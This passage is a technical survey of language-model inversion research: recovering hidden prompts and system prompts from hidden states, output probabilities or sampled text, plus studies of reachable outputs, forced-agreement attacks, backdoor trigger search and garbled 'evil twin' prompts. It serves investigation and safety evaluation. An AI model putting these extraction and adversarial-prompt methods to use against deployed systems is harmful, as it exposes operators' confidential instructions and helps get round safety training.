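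However, much of that fall may occur simply because longer texts differ in more tokens. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so going from 16 to 512 tokens multiplies the number of differing tokens by about 32. The normalized margins stayed roughly level, so the distance between states does not grow to match. The ratio would therefore fall even if a single changed word remained just as easy to detect, and random pairs of texts provide little evidence about single changed words.

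A better reason to doubt that hidden states determine the prompt comes from theory. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) compares two sequences that are identical except that one repeats its last token once more. Under certain conditions, their final states become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, until the difference is too small for the computer's number format to represent. Roughly, attention averages over all the tokens, so one more copy among n tokens shifts the average by about 1/n.

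That result covers only a repeated last token. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a more general continuity result for decoder-only models. The proof is harder than for models in which every token attends to the whole input, because the earliest tokens have more influence. Changing the first token can greatly alter the representations of the next few, which have few other tokens to average over.

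None of this contradicts the injectivity theorem, since two states can be extremely close without being equal. It also fits what Nikolaou and colleagues found in their closest pairs. Most were nearly identical pieces of code, one with one or more extra line breaks at the end, and few investigators would mind confusing two such prompts.

### From probabilities back to the hidden state

Outsiders rarely see a model's hidden states, but some services reveal next-token probabilities. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues show that a full set of these probabilities can be as informative as the final hidden state.

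Let h be the final hidden state, with D coordinates, after the last normalization step. The model multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row wᵢ for each token, so token i has the logit wᵢ·h. Softmax then gives

log pᵢ = wᵢ·h − log Σ exp(wⱼ·h).

The last term is the same for every token. If we choose a reference token r and subtract its log-probability, that term cancels and leaves

log(pᵢ/pᵣ) = (wᵢ − wᵣ)·h.

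The left side comes from the probabilities, and the right side is linear in h. Doing this for D tokens gives D linear equations, y = Ah, where the rows of A are the differences wᵢ − wᵣ.

These equations determine h if A has rank D, meaning that none of its rows is a linear combination of the others. Anyone who knows W can then calculate h = A⁻¹y. Even without W, y is enough to distinguish prompts, because it is an invertible linear transformation of h, so two different states always give different values of y.

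For example, let h = (1, 2), and let three tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). With the third token as the reference, the two log-ratios are 1 and 2, which are the coordinates of h. If the second row were (2, 0) instead, the rank condition would fail. The log-ratios would still be 1 and 2, but every state whose first coordinate is 1 would give the same probabilities, whatever its second coordinate.

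In real models the rows of A may be almost dependent, which makes the equations ill-conditioned, like the two nearly parallel lines in the first section. This is probably why Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues found that their method worked better with D + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first D in the vocabulary. The smallest singular value of A measures how close its rows are to being dependent. If it were 0.01, an error in the log-ratios could become 100 times as large in the recovered state.

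An outsider who sees D + 1 of the probabilities can solve these equations for h, which determines the rest. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues put that number at roughly 4,600 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. If a service shows only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, an outsider has 19 equations for thousands of unknowns, which is too few to determine h.

Recovering the prompt from h requires a small extension of the injectivity theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues prove the theorem for the state before the last normalization step, which can discard the average of the coordinates. A similar proof should work after that step, because normalization is analytic and it is enough to find, for each pair of prompts, one parameter setting that still gives them different states after normalization.

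In principle, exact next-token probabilities identify the prompt. But they give an outsider only the hidden state at the prompt's last position, and there is no efficient method for recovering the exact prompt from that state alone. The probabilities for later tokens reveal more states, but these belong to the response, and SIPIT has to start from the prompt's first token. Researchers who work from probabilities therefore train a second model to guess the prompt.

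### How many prompts fit into 16-bit numbers

The proof of injectivity barely depends on how many numbers a hidden state has. By the same argument, the exact log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities would almost surely identify the prompt, because a single real number has infinitely many digits. Computers store only a few of those digits, so a stored hidden state can distinguish only finitely many prompts.

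Consider a model whose hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, stored as 16-bit numbers. The state takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, so it can have at most 2^65,536 different values. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries log₂(128,000) ≈ 16.97 bits, so there are about 2^(16.97·T) prompts of T tokens. Once 16.97·T exceeds 65,536, there are more prompts than states, and at least two prompts must share one. Coarser rounding brings that point closer:

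| Bits per coordinate | Bits in the state | Shortest prompts that must include a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 3,863 tokens |
| 8 | 32,768 | 1,932 tokens |
| 4 | 16,384 | 966 tokens |

Collisions become unavoidable at these lengths, but they can appear much earlier. Von Strauss found 1,713 colliding pairs among 100,000 prompts when states were rounded to 4 bits per coordinate, even though each rounded state has 16,384 bits and 17 bits are enough to number all the prompts. This can happen because the states of real prompts are not spread evenly over all the values that the format allows.

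The count also includes every possible string of tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Readable text is more predictable, so it carries fewer bits per token. If it carried 4 bits per token, collisions among readable prompts would become unavoidable only beyond about 16,400 tokens. An investigator who assumes the prompt was readable can therefore work with longer prompts.

The theorem and the count do not conflict, because the theorem applies to states with unlimited precision and the count applies to those states after rounding, which is not analytic. The theorem's "with probability one" also may not hold on a computer. Parameters stored in a fixed number of bits can take only finitely many values, so a random draw can land exactly on a value that causes a collision. This is probably very rare, but the proof no longer rules it out.

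A model's full probabilities contain no more information about the prompt than its stored state does. The model calculates all 128,000 probabilities from the state's 4,096 coordinates, so two prompts with the same stored state also get the same probabilities.

The limit applies differently when the hidden states at every position are available. Each new token then adds another 65,536 bits of data, and SIPIT needs only about 17 of them to identify the token. A 10,000-token prompt may therefore be fully recoverable from all its hidden states, even if its last state and the probabilities calculated from it fit many other prompts equally well.

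## How much of the prompt can be recovered from probabilities or from text?

An inverter is a model trained on pairs of prompts and outputs to guess the prompts behind new outputs. For Llama 2 Chat, an open model from 2023, the best inverter that works from probabilities recovers about half of ordinary prompts word for word. It recovers 13% of the prompts in a set that includes many attempts to provoke harmful answers.

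These percentages depend on what counts as recovery. Exact match is the share of test prompts that the inverter reproduces in full. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared tokens, whatever their order. For example, one hidden prompt began "Come up with an essay on the importance of emotions in decision-making", and an inverter returned "Write an essay about the importance of empathy". If we count words instead of tokens, the quoted passages have 12 and 8 words and share 5, so F1 is 2 × 5/(12 + 8), or 50%, while the exact-match score is zero.

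BLEU compares short runs of words, so word order affects the score. Cosine similarity compares embeddings, which are meant to capture each text's meaning, and is a very lenient measure. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 84 out of 100 on a dataset where BLEU was 2.5 and almost no recovered prompt matched the original exactly.

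### One set of probabilities

Logit2Text, the inverter that Morris and colleagues built in 2023, takes as its only input the probability of each of the 32,000 tokens that Llama 2 could write immediately after the prompt. It is a version of T5, a small pretrained language model whose encoder takes in a sequence and whose decoder writes text. T5 expects each item in the sequence to be a list of 768 numbers, so Morris and colleagues took the logarithms of the probabilities, cut them into 42 pieces of that length and put each piece through its own small network before passing it to T5. They trained the inverter on about two million prompts from the Instructions-2M collection.

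The next token depends mostly on the last few words, but its probabilities also hold traces of earlier ones. Morris and colleagues tested this by replacing one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts. When the replaced word was far from the end, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities could fall to almost zero, because it gives most weight to the most likely tokens. But the stored 16-bit numbers still differed when compared bit by bit. Much of the trace is in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never write.

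Using output probabilities, Logit2Text recovered 23.4% of held-out prompts exactly from the conversation-tuned Llama 2 Chat and 26.6% from the base model. When Morris and colleagues trained T5 on one sampled response instead of the probabilities, it recovered no prompts exactly, although its token F1 was 65%.

Few services return all 32,000 probabilities, but some let users add a bias to a token's logit, which is enough to work the probabilities out. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "all" has a logit of 1.2 and "that" has a logit of −0.5, so "that" becomes the top choice once its bias exceeds 1.7. A user who finds this threshold by binary search knows the gap between the two logits. Doing this for every token to 16 bits of precision takes about half a million queries, so Logit2Text is expensive to use against a real service.

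### Probabilities over many steps

PILS, which Nazir and colleagues published in 2025, uses the probabilities from up to 64 steps of the response. Because log-probabilities are linearly related to hidden states, PILS can compress each step's probabilities to about as many numbers as the hidden state has coordinates. The inverter is again T5, which takes each step's compressed vector as if it were a token. Storage is still a burden, since the compressed data for 16 steps of two million training prompts takes up more than 500 gigabytes.

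The table gives the percentage of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The familiar prompts come from the same collection as the inverters' training data. The code prompts and Anthropic HH, a collection about helpfulness and harmlessness with a lot of toxic content, were not used in training.

| Inverter | Steps in training | Steps in testing | Familiar prompts | Code prompts | Anthropic HH |
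|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit2Text (tuned for this model) | 1 | 1 | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| PILS | 1 | 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS | 16 | 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS | 16 | 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| PILS | 32 | 32 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| PILS | 32 | 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

Nazir and colleagues' headline improvement on code, from 17% to 60%, uses a different baseline from the one in the table. The 17% is the result for output2prompt, Zhang and colleagues' method, which works from text.

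More steps help largely because models repeat their prompts. Nazir and colleagues added steps one at a time and noted when each word of a prompt became recoverable. In one case, "afraid" became recoverable when the response reached the word "fear". The link is sometimes less clear, as when "felt" became recoverable after the model wrote "have". A response may also take many steps to reach the later parts of a long prompt, which would explain why an inverter trained on 16 steps more than doubled its score on code when it received 32.

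Base models often repeat the prompt verbatim, which makes an inverter hardly necessary. Morris and colleagues asked base Llama 2 for the hidden text using a set of handwritten requests. The best request, chosen in hindsight, recovered 61.5% of the code prompts and 64.5% of the Anthropic HH prompts exactly, while PILS recovered 48.1% and 35.4%. No request recovered any prompt exactly from Llama 2 Chat, because developers train chat models to avoid such repetition. Chat models still paraphrase their prompts, and PILS can use those paraphrases.

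In principle, the later steps add no information. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole response and every set of probabilities, so if the first set identifies the prompt, the later ones follow from it. Rounding could give two prompts the same first set, but it probably doesn't here, because 64-token prompts are far shorter than those for which such collisions become unavoidable, and von Strauss found none at this precision in similar models. The rise from 24% to 51% therefore seems to occur because the inverter can use a repeated or paraphrased word much more easily than a faint pattern in thousands of numbers.

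Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 2024, was harder to invert than Llama 2 Chat. With 32 steps in testing, PILS recovered 32.6% of familiar prompts, 21.6% of code prompts and 5.1% of Anthropic HH prompts. Nazir and colleagues suspect that more thorough safety and instruction training is the reason. But they never tested this inverter on 64 steps, so the fair comparison is with the 45.4% that PILS recovered from Llama 2 Chat after training on 16 steps and testing on 32. They also trained it for 50 passes through the data instead of 100, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

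Hidden system prompts are even harder to recover. On two collections of them, PILS reached a token F1 of only 38% and 34%, or 51% and 44% after further training on 50 examples from each. Nazir and colleagues asked the model only one question, "Who are you?", and an answer to it can leave out most of a developer's instructions.

### Sixty-four responses, five, or one

Most outsiders can get only a model's text, not its probabilities. Output2prompt, by Zhang and colleagues, collects 64 responses to the same hidden prompt, sampled at a temperature of 1.5 so that they differ. A T5 encoder processes each response separately, and the decoder writes one prompt from all the encodings. After training on only 30,000 prompts, output2prompt recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat and 41.0% from base Llama 2. Without access to probabilities, it came close to Logit2Text's result on the chat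 model.

Repeated sampling is a crude way to measure probabilities. If a token has a probability of 0.44, its frequency among 64 responses has a standard error of 0.06, and a one-in-a-million token will almost certainly not appear. Going from 64 responses to 256 halves the standard error, but it raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7. Extra responses can't remove information, so at least part of this plateau probably comes from the inverter, which had trained on 64 responses per prompt.

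Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, use five responses and no training. They ask GPT-3.5 for five candidate prompts, run each one, and measure how many words its response shares with each of the five originals. A candidate's score is the average of its mean overlap and its highest overlap. GPT-3.5 then describes how each candidate's response differs from the originals and revises the candidate accordingly, for five rounds.

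Li and Klabjan's examples show why several responses are better than one. Given a single response about start-up ideas, GPT-3.5 guessed a prompt that mentioned customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, all of which came from the response. Given five responses, it no longer made this mistake, because the prompt's own content tends to recur across responses while such details vary. Li and Klabjan report cosine similarities 6.2% higher than output2prompt's on Llama 2 Chat and 10.9% higher on GPT-3.5, but cosine similarity is a lenient measure, so this is weak evidence that they found the actual prompts.

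An investigator trying to recover a user prompt may have only one response to work from. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* addresses this case with a method called Inv²A. A small encoder turns the response into vectors that the target model can take as input, and the target, with its weights frozen, generates a guess at the prompt from them. The encoder is first trained to give similar vectors to different responses from the same prompt, and then to produce vectors from which the target generates the right prompt. The investigator needs the target's weights, but not its probabilities or hidden states for the original prompt.

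Inv²A recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly from single responses by Llama 2 Chat, averaged over eight datasets, compared with 4.0% for a retrained output2prompt. Given eight responses per system prompt, Inv²A recovered only 0.4% of system prompts exactly, though GPT-4o judged 94% of its guesses to be good matches.

Inv²A is based on the idea that a language model already contains an approximate inverse of itself, but one of the paper's own tests makes this less convincing. When Qwen2, a different language model, replaced the target as the decoder, exact recovery fell only from 6.65% to 6.55% and BLEU from 35.2 to 33.4. Most of the benefit seems to come from having any capable language model write the prompt.

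### Previous-token prediction and its exact-match score

In July 2026, Suhail and colleagues introduced previous-token prediction, which also works from one response. It trains a language model, the inverter, to write backwards. If a prompt and response together read "what is two plus two ? four", the inverter trains on "four ? two plus two is what". Given a new response in reverse, the inverter generates the prompt from its last token to its first.

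The rules of probability allow this as readily as writing forwards. For a prompt x of n tokens and a response y,

P(x | y) = Π P(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, …, xₙ, y).

*BayesPrompt* explains that a backward model is a separate network, which has to learn its own patterns from reversed text. Running the original model in reverse therefore can't produce these probabilities.

Suhail and colleagues get that text from the target, Qwen3-0.6B. They start one sequence from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, let the model extend each sequence to 256 tokens, and reverse the sequences. Each pass generates about 38 million tokens. They then fine-tune the inverter on 400 prompts of 25 to 30 tokens from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, paired with Qwen's responses.

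For 100 other ShareGPT prompts, they compared each recovered prompt with the original, then ran it through Qwen and compared the new response with the old one:

| Metric | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Exact" | 64.8 | 61.8 |
| BLEU | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 67.0 | 71.4 |
| Token F1 | 63.6 | 61.1 |
| Cosine similarity | 86.1 | 88.1 |

Suhail and colleagues report an exact-match rate of 65% from a single response, which would beat the best result of PILS, but the figure can't be the share of prompts recovered exactly. They define an exact match as a recovered prompt identical to the original. Any such prompt would also score 100 on BLEU and token F1, so the averages of those metrics could not be lower than the exact-match rate, yet both are. The unrounded figure, 64.77%, also can't be a share of 100 prompts in a single run.

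The response column has a similar problem. If Qwen decoded greedily, identical prompts would give identical responses, so the response score would be at least as high as the prompt score. If it sampled, long responses would hardly ever match in full.

The score may instead be token accuracy, which *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) defines as the share of positions where the recovered token is right:

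accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[x̂ᵢ = xᵢ].

A ten-token prompt with one wrong token scores 90% by this measure and zero by exact match. The token F1 scores also look unusual. In the same comparison, output2prompt gets a ROUGE-L of 70 but a token F1 of 21, although words in a shared sequence should normally count as shared tokens.

The true exact-match rate may still be high. Suhail and colleagues describe a large group of near-perfect scores and a smaller group of low ones. If the ±4.54 they give beside the 64.77 is a standard error over 100 prompts, most prompts must have scored near 0 or 100. The 64.77 still should not be ranked against PILS, especially because the prompts were short and came from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

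Suhail and colleagues found the chat version of Qwen easier to invert than the base version, with an "exact" score of 65 against 35. But in the earlier studies, PILS, Logit2Text and output2prompt all did better on the familiar prompts with base Llama 2 than with its chat version. The studies differ in models, prompts and metrics, so we can't tell whether instruction training generally makes inversion harder or easier.

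### What the inverter adds

An inverter's guess draws on the prompts it trained on as well as on the output in front of it. If it learned perfectly from its training pairs, it would give each prompt x the probability

P(x | y) ∝ P_train(x) · P(y | x),

where P_train(x) is how common x was among the training prompts. The second factor comes from the target model and the first from whoever assembled the training data. When the output leaves several prompts open, the inverter will lean towards the kind it has met most often. In other words, it supplies a prior.

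Logit2Text made one mistake of this kind when the hidden prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck, whose *Of Mice and Men* appeared in 1937, won the Nobel Prize that year. It returned a question of the same form about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize, and gave that book's correct publication date, 1951. Morris and colleagues found that the target's raw probabilities favored neither title. The target's output evidently conveyed the form of the question, and T5 filled in a book from its training.

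Output2prompt shows the same tendency in the length of its guesses. Zhang and colleagues trained it on system prompts of about 200 tokens, and its guesses stayed near that length regardless of how long the real prompts were. The guesses averaged 173 tokens when the real prompts averaged 108, and 204 tokens when the real prompts averaged 433.

Scores on unfamiliar prompts also suggest that the inverter relies on knowing what prompts tend to look like. Output2prompt's BLEU fell from 57 on familiar prompts to 4 on Unnatural Instructions, a set of prompts written by an OpenAI model. Fine-tuning on 50 or 100 of the new prompts (the paper gives both numbers) raised it to 30. The inverter probably improved by learning what the new prompts look like, because it had already trained on Llama 2 Chat's responses to 30,000 prompts, and a few dozen more could hardly have taught it much about how that model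 responds.

Previous-token prediction is just as sensitive to its fine-tuning data. It reached a BLEU of 63 on ShareGPT after fine-tuning on 400 ShareGPT prompts, but only 26 after fine-tuning on 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M. Suhail and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly adjusts formatting, because the inverter's accuracy changed little during it. But a gap this large suggests that the inverter also learns from the fine-tuning data which prompts are likely.

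A drop on new data does not by itself prove that recovery depends on the training data, since some prompts are harder to recover than others. With one step, PILS exactly recovers 24% of familiar prompts but only 3% of unfamiliar code prompts. With 64 steps, it recovers 51% of the familiar prompts and 60% of the code prompts. The training data matter most when the output is hard to interpret, and less once the response starts to repeat the prompt.

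This is a problem for anyone investigating unsafe behavior, because the prompt that caused it may be unlike anything in the training data. The inverter will then tend to return a more ordinary prompt, and the investigator can't tell from the guess alone that this has happened.

### Lost information or a weak inverter?

Zhang and colleagues note that recovery can fail either because the output does not contain enough information to identify the prompt or because the inverter did not use the information that was there. A better inverter can fix the second problem, but the first requires a different observation.

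Testing different inverters on the same output can help show whether the output lacks information about the prompt or the inverter missed it. If a second inverter recovers more, the output contained information that the first one missed. The standard version of Logit2Text and one-step PILS start from equivalent data, yet they recovered 17.0% and 24.3% of familiar prompts, respectively, from Llama 2 Chat. The training data make an even larger difference. In the Inv²A study, a retrained Logit2Text recovered only 0.05% of prompts, probably because it had at most 120,000 training prompts instead of two million.

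The Inv²A study also compared three methods of recovering Anthropic HH prompts from Llama 2 13B's text responses. Output2prompt recovered 0.75% of the prompts exactly, GPT-4o recovered 6.15% with only four examples to learn from, and Inv²A recovered 6.3%. On familiar kinds of prompt, output2prompt did better than GPT-4o (4.3% against 2.2%). Most of output2prompt's failures on Anthropic HH may have been unavoidable, but at least some were due to the method.

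*GPT, But Backwards* (2025) uses no trained inverter. Its method, SODA, searches for an input whose logits match the observed ones. The researchers tested it on a version of the language model Pythia that the organizers of a 2023 competition had trained to produce insecure commands or offensive text in response to secret triggers. In under 1,000 search steps, SODA found some of the exact triggers, not just other inputs with the same effect. The paper predicts that a trained inverter would be unlikely to find them because they are deliberately unlike normal prompts. For these triggers at least, the logits contained enough information for a search to succeed. Similarly, most of the errors made by the hidden-state search in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* disappeared when it considered more candidates.

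These experiments all show that information about the prompts was present. A better method might recover the remaining prompts, so the failures do not show that information was absent. Morris and colleagues say that they did not estimate the upper limit on how much can be recovered.

The opposite experiment keeps the inverter fixed and removes part of its input. *PRISM* (2026) does this with a network that lists a prompt's instructions from the target model's internal activations during the response. With the response held fixed, the network recovered 77% of the instructions. This fell to 54% when the target could not attend to the prompt, and to 44% when the user's prompt was removed and only the response remained.

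The response alone therefore conveyed a good part of the instructions, but much less than the activations did. Recovery without the prompt was highest for benign requests, at still 83%. It was 23% for hidden objectives, although these may be harder to recover under any conditions. The network had never been trained on activations altered in this way, so its own errors may account for some of the decline. With the prompt available, it also recovered 61.5% of the instructions from a set of harmful prompts that never made the target comply. The text of a refusal alone would give an investigator far less information.

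Sometimes the responses don't contain the information needed to recover the prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that tells a chatbot to act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then as a futurist. If nobody types that word, the responses can be identical to those from a prompt with only the historian's instructions. Neither more responses to ordinary questions nor a better inverter would then reveal the futurist instructions. An investigator looking for a hidden trigger in a chatbot's instructions faces the same difficulty.

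When researchers know the true prompt, they can investigate each of an inverter's failures by running its wrong guess through the target model. If the guess makes the observed output much less likely than the true prompt does, the inverter missed evidence in the output. If both make it about equally likely, the output isn't evidence for one over the other. The response scores for previous-token prediction come close to this test, but they average failures together with successes. To learn how often wrong prompts work as well as the true one, we would need the scores for the wrong prompts alone.

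## How many different prompts produce the same behavior?

A prompt other than the original can produce the same behavior just as well, and how often this happens depends mainly on how exactly we specify the output. Under greedy decoding, some long token strings can't be produced by any prompt, while a loosely described behavior can have too many prompts to list.

### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

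Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, with the inputs available. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, apply it to language models. Suppose the model must read a fixed passage x₀, and a user can put up to k tokens of their own, u, in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that some choice of u produces:

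R(x₀, k) = {y : the model writes y after reading u + x₀, for some u of at most k tokens}.

They assume greedy decoding, so that each prompt has exactly one output.

In their experiments, they took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a single target token for the model to write next, and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the target the model's top choice. When the target was the token that actually came next in the article, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time on each of three models. For the 75 tokens the model already ranked as most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. For tokens drawn at random from the whole ranking, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7B.

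Even so, prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely one. Among the random targets that the search reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to how long the prompt had to be. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss an output just because the model gives it a very low probability in one context.

These percentages are lower bounds, because the failed searches don't prove that those outputs are out of reach. Proving that takes a theorem, and Bhargava and colleagues prove one for a single attention layer. The fixed passage makes its own contribution to the layer's output, and the user's k tokens have to cancel whatever part of it points away from the desired output. If that part has size c at any position, the desired output is unreachable when

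c > k·γ,

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed passage and the largest embedding that the user's tokens can have. The right side grows with k, so the theorem rules out less and less as prompts get longer. A full model stacks many such layers with other components between them, so the theorem doesn't put any particular sentence out of reach.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. They prove that a standard transformer is almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output has an input that produces it. This is because each part of the network adds a correction of limited size to its input. The size is limited because the network normalizes the input before calculating the correction. Suppose the input is a single number, the correction always lies between −1 and 1, and the target output is 5. An input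 of 3 gives at most 4, and an input of 7 gives at least 6. Since the output varies continuously, some input in between must give exactly 5. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to thousands of coordinates.

Jiang and Haghtalab found inputs that made GPT-2 produce each of the 45 target texts they tried, including strings of up to 50 random words and 20 sentences from newspaper articles published years after the model was trained. But these inputs were lists of freely adjustable numbers, which need not correspond to any tokens. The model also produced each text all at once, one word per position, instead of writing each word after reading the previous one.

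Both differences matter. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly apply to text prompts, and they prove that surjectivity fails when the network takes its own output vector as the next input. Since the corrections are bounded, the second output vector can't be far from the first. (A chatbot feeds back a token instead of a vector, so this proof doesn't make any text unreachable either.)

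Some tokens might never be the top choice, whatever the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state h has one coordinate and three tokens have rows 1, 2 and 3 in the output matrix, giving them logits h, 2h and 3h. The third token has the highest logit when h is positive and the first when h is negative, so the second is never the top choice. The same happens in a real model to any token whose row is a weighted average of other tokens' rows. Jiang and Haghtalab claim only that a suitable state can force a token if some direction separates its row from all the others. With thousands of coordinates, tokens that fail this condition are presumably rare.

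For longer text, counting alone proves that some responses are unreachable. Suppose the prompt and response must share a window of 100 tokens, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are about 10²⁸² responses of 60 tokens, but only about 10¹⁸⁸ prompts that leave room for them. Under greedy decoding each prompt produces one response, so at most about one in 10⁹⁴ of these responses has a prompt that produces it. The unreachable responses are nearly all gibberish, so this result gives a safety evaluator little reassurance.

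### Prompts that contain the answer

Shorter responses often have a trivial solution, "Repeat after me" followed by the target. If the model obeys, this works for every response that fits into the context window twice with room for the instruction. The evaluator can then find a prompt for almost any harmful text, but learns only that the model can copy. Jiang and Haghtalab note that whoever writes such a prompt must already know the harmful text in detail, so the response gives them no new information. Bhargava and colleagues exclude an even more direct shortcut, in which the user types the desired output in the model's place.

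A useful definition of a behavior therefore has to exclude prompts that supply the target. Banning prompts that contain the target verbatim is not enough, because a user could write it backwards or in French. For the bank's chatbot, a better definition would require the response to contain account-takeover instructions that did not appear in the prompt in any form. Other harms need a different rule. If a children's app should never display a certain slur, repeating the slur from the prompt may count as a failure too.

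Some prompts force only a harmless part of the response. Jiang and Haghtalab describe attacks that make a model open with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", after which it may write harmful material the attacker did not have. A rule that excludes prompts for supplying the target should still allow these, because the prompt does not supply the harmful material.

A response that opens by agreeing to a request does not prove that the model will carry it out. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, found that Llama 2 often refused even after they had forced it to agree. In one case, the prompt produced the target string, a cheerful offer to explain how a minor could buy a gun illegally, but the model then wrote "Just kidding" and declined.

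Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, define reachability for described behaviors directly. A readout function gives each response a value, such as safe or unsafe, or a formality score from 0 to 1. The question is then which values the user can reach. Their method samples prompts from a chosen distribution and records the value of each response. If there are N possible values, it needs

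m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

samples to find, with confidence 1 − δ, every value that occurs with probability at least p. For a safe-or-unsafe verdict with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 368 samples. If all 368 responses are safe, the evaluator can be 95% confident that unsafe responses have a probability below 1%.

That guarantee covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution. In the invented bank example, the garbled prompt D makes up one message in 10,000, so a sample of 368 messages would include it less than 4% of the time. An evaluator could easily certify the chatbot without seeing the prompt that works best.

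The experiments in *GenCtrl* show that the range of behavior a model produces can depend heavily on the prompts sampled. Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories at various levels of formality and gave them feedback over five turns. None of the models covered the full range of formality when the request included no examples, although the researchers had checked by hand that prompts for the requested levels existed. Two of the three did so when given five examples.

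### Why longer prompts must share outputs

Counting also shows that many prompts must produce the same output. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens but only about 3 × 10²³ responses of five tokens. If the model always gives a five-token response, each response comes from at least 3 × 10⁷⁰ prompts on average. A yes-or-no verdict is far less informative than the response, giving at most one of the roughly 312 bits needed to identify one of these prompts.

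These figures are averages. A stock refusal probably has far more prompts than average, and some responses have none. Similarly, at least half of all prompts must receive the same verdict, but that verdict is presumably "harmless". Counting alone therefore doesn't prove that a harmful behavior has many prompts.

The solution set can only grow as the target becomes looser. Let x* be the original prompt, g(x) the greedy response to any prompt x, and c a criterion that g(x*) meets. Then

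{x : P(· | x) = P(· | x*)} ⊆ {x : g(x) = g(x*)} ⊆ {x : g(x) meets c}.

The set on the left contains the prompts that give exactly the same probabilities as the original. It should contain only x*, because exact probabilities almost surely identify the prompt. The middle set contains every prompt that produces the same greedy text as the original, and the set on the right adds every prompt whose greedy text is different but still meets the criterion.

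The left set can have one member while the middle set has a vast number, because greedy decoding uses only the top token at each step. In terms of hidden states, token i is the top choice throughout the region where

wᵢ·h > wⱼ·h for every other token j.

An injective model maps different prompts to different hidden states, but many of those states can produce the same behavior. Nikolaou and colleagues tested 10,000 passages that all led to the word "dog", and their hidden states all differed.

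### Garbled prompts that work like ordinary ones

Melamed and colleagues found garbled prompts, which they call "evil twins", that approximate the original prompt's whole distribution of responses, not just its most likely one. They searched for an evil twin of each of 100 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training chatbots, using 100 sampled responses per instruction.

The table shows the earlier example about AI and three others. For each, it gives the KL divergence from the original prompt for the twin and for the prompt GPT-4 guessed using the same responses.

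| Original prompt | Original | GPT-4's guess | Garbled twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI | 0 | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| Describe the star formation process | 0 | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 0 | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil | 0 | 19.4 | 3.7 |

GPT-4's guesses read like paraphrases. For the first prompt, it suggested "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?", which a person would answer in much the same way as the original. But across all 100 prompts, one of the more effective versions of the search came closer to the original's distribution than GPT-4's guess did 92% of the time. Similarity in meaning is therefore a poor guide to how closely a prompt reproduces that distribution.

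Still, none of these twins is exact, since all their divergences are above zero. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.3 means that the original prompt makes a typical response about 74 (e^4.3) times as probable as the twin does. Someone with both prompts could usually tell from a few responses which one had produced them. Near-twins are compatible with injectivity, which only rules out exact equality.

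The original prompt would also have scored better than its twin on the responses used in the search, but the search did not find it. A prompt that reproduces the output well can be very different from the one actually used, even when the data are good enough to tell them apart.

Many twins also work on models that played no part in the search, as the earlier results for Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Haiku showed. On GPT-4, 62 of the 100 twins got the top rating for answering the original prompt, compared with 71 on Vicuna, the model they were made for. Melamed and colleagues also compared different sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. Garbled prompts transferred well from larger versions to smaller ones, but less well from smaller to larger.

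### What the odd tokens do

Transfer is less surprising if garbled prompts contain cues that most language models would respond to. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) found such cues. The researchers let Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then collected garbled ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. Their final set had 208 continuations, averaging about eight tokens. Each continuation therefore has at least two very different prompts, an ordinary passage of around 39 tokens and a garbled string of ten.

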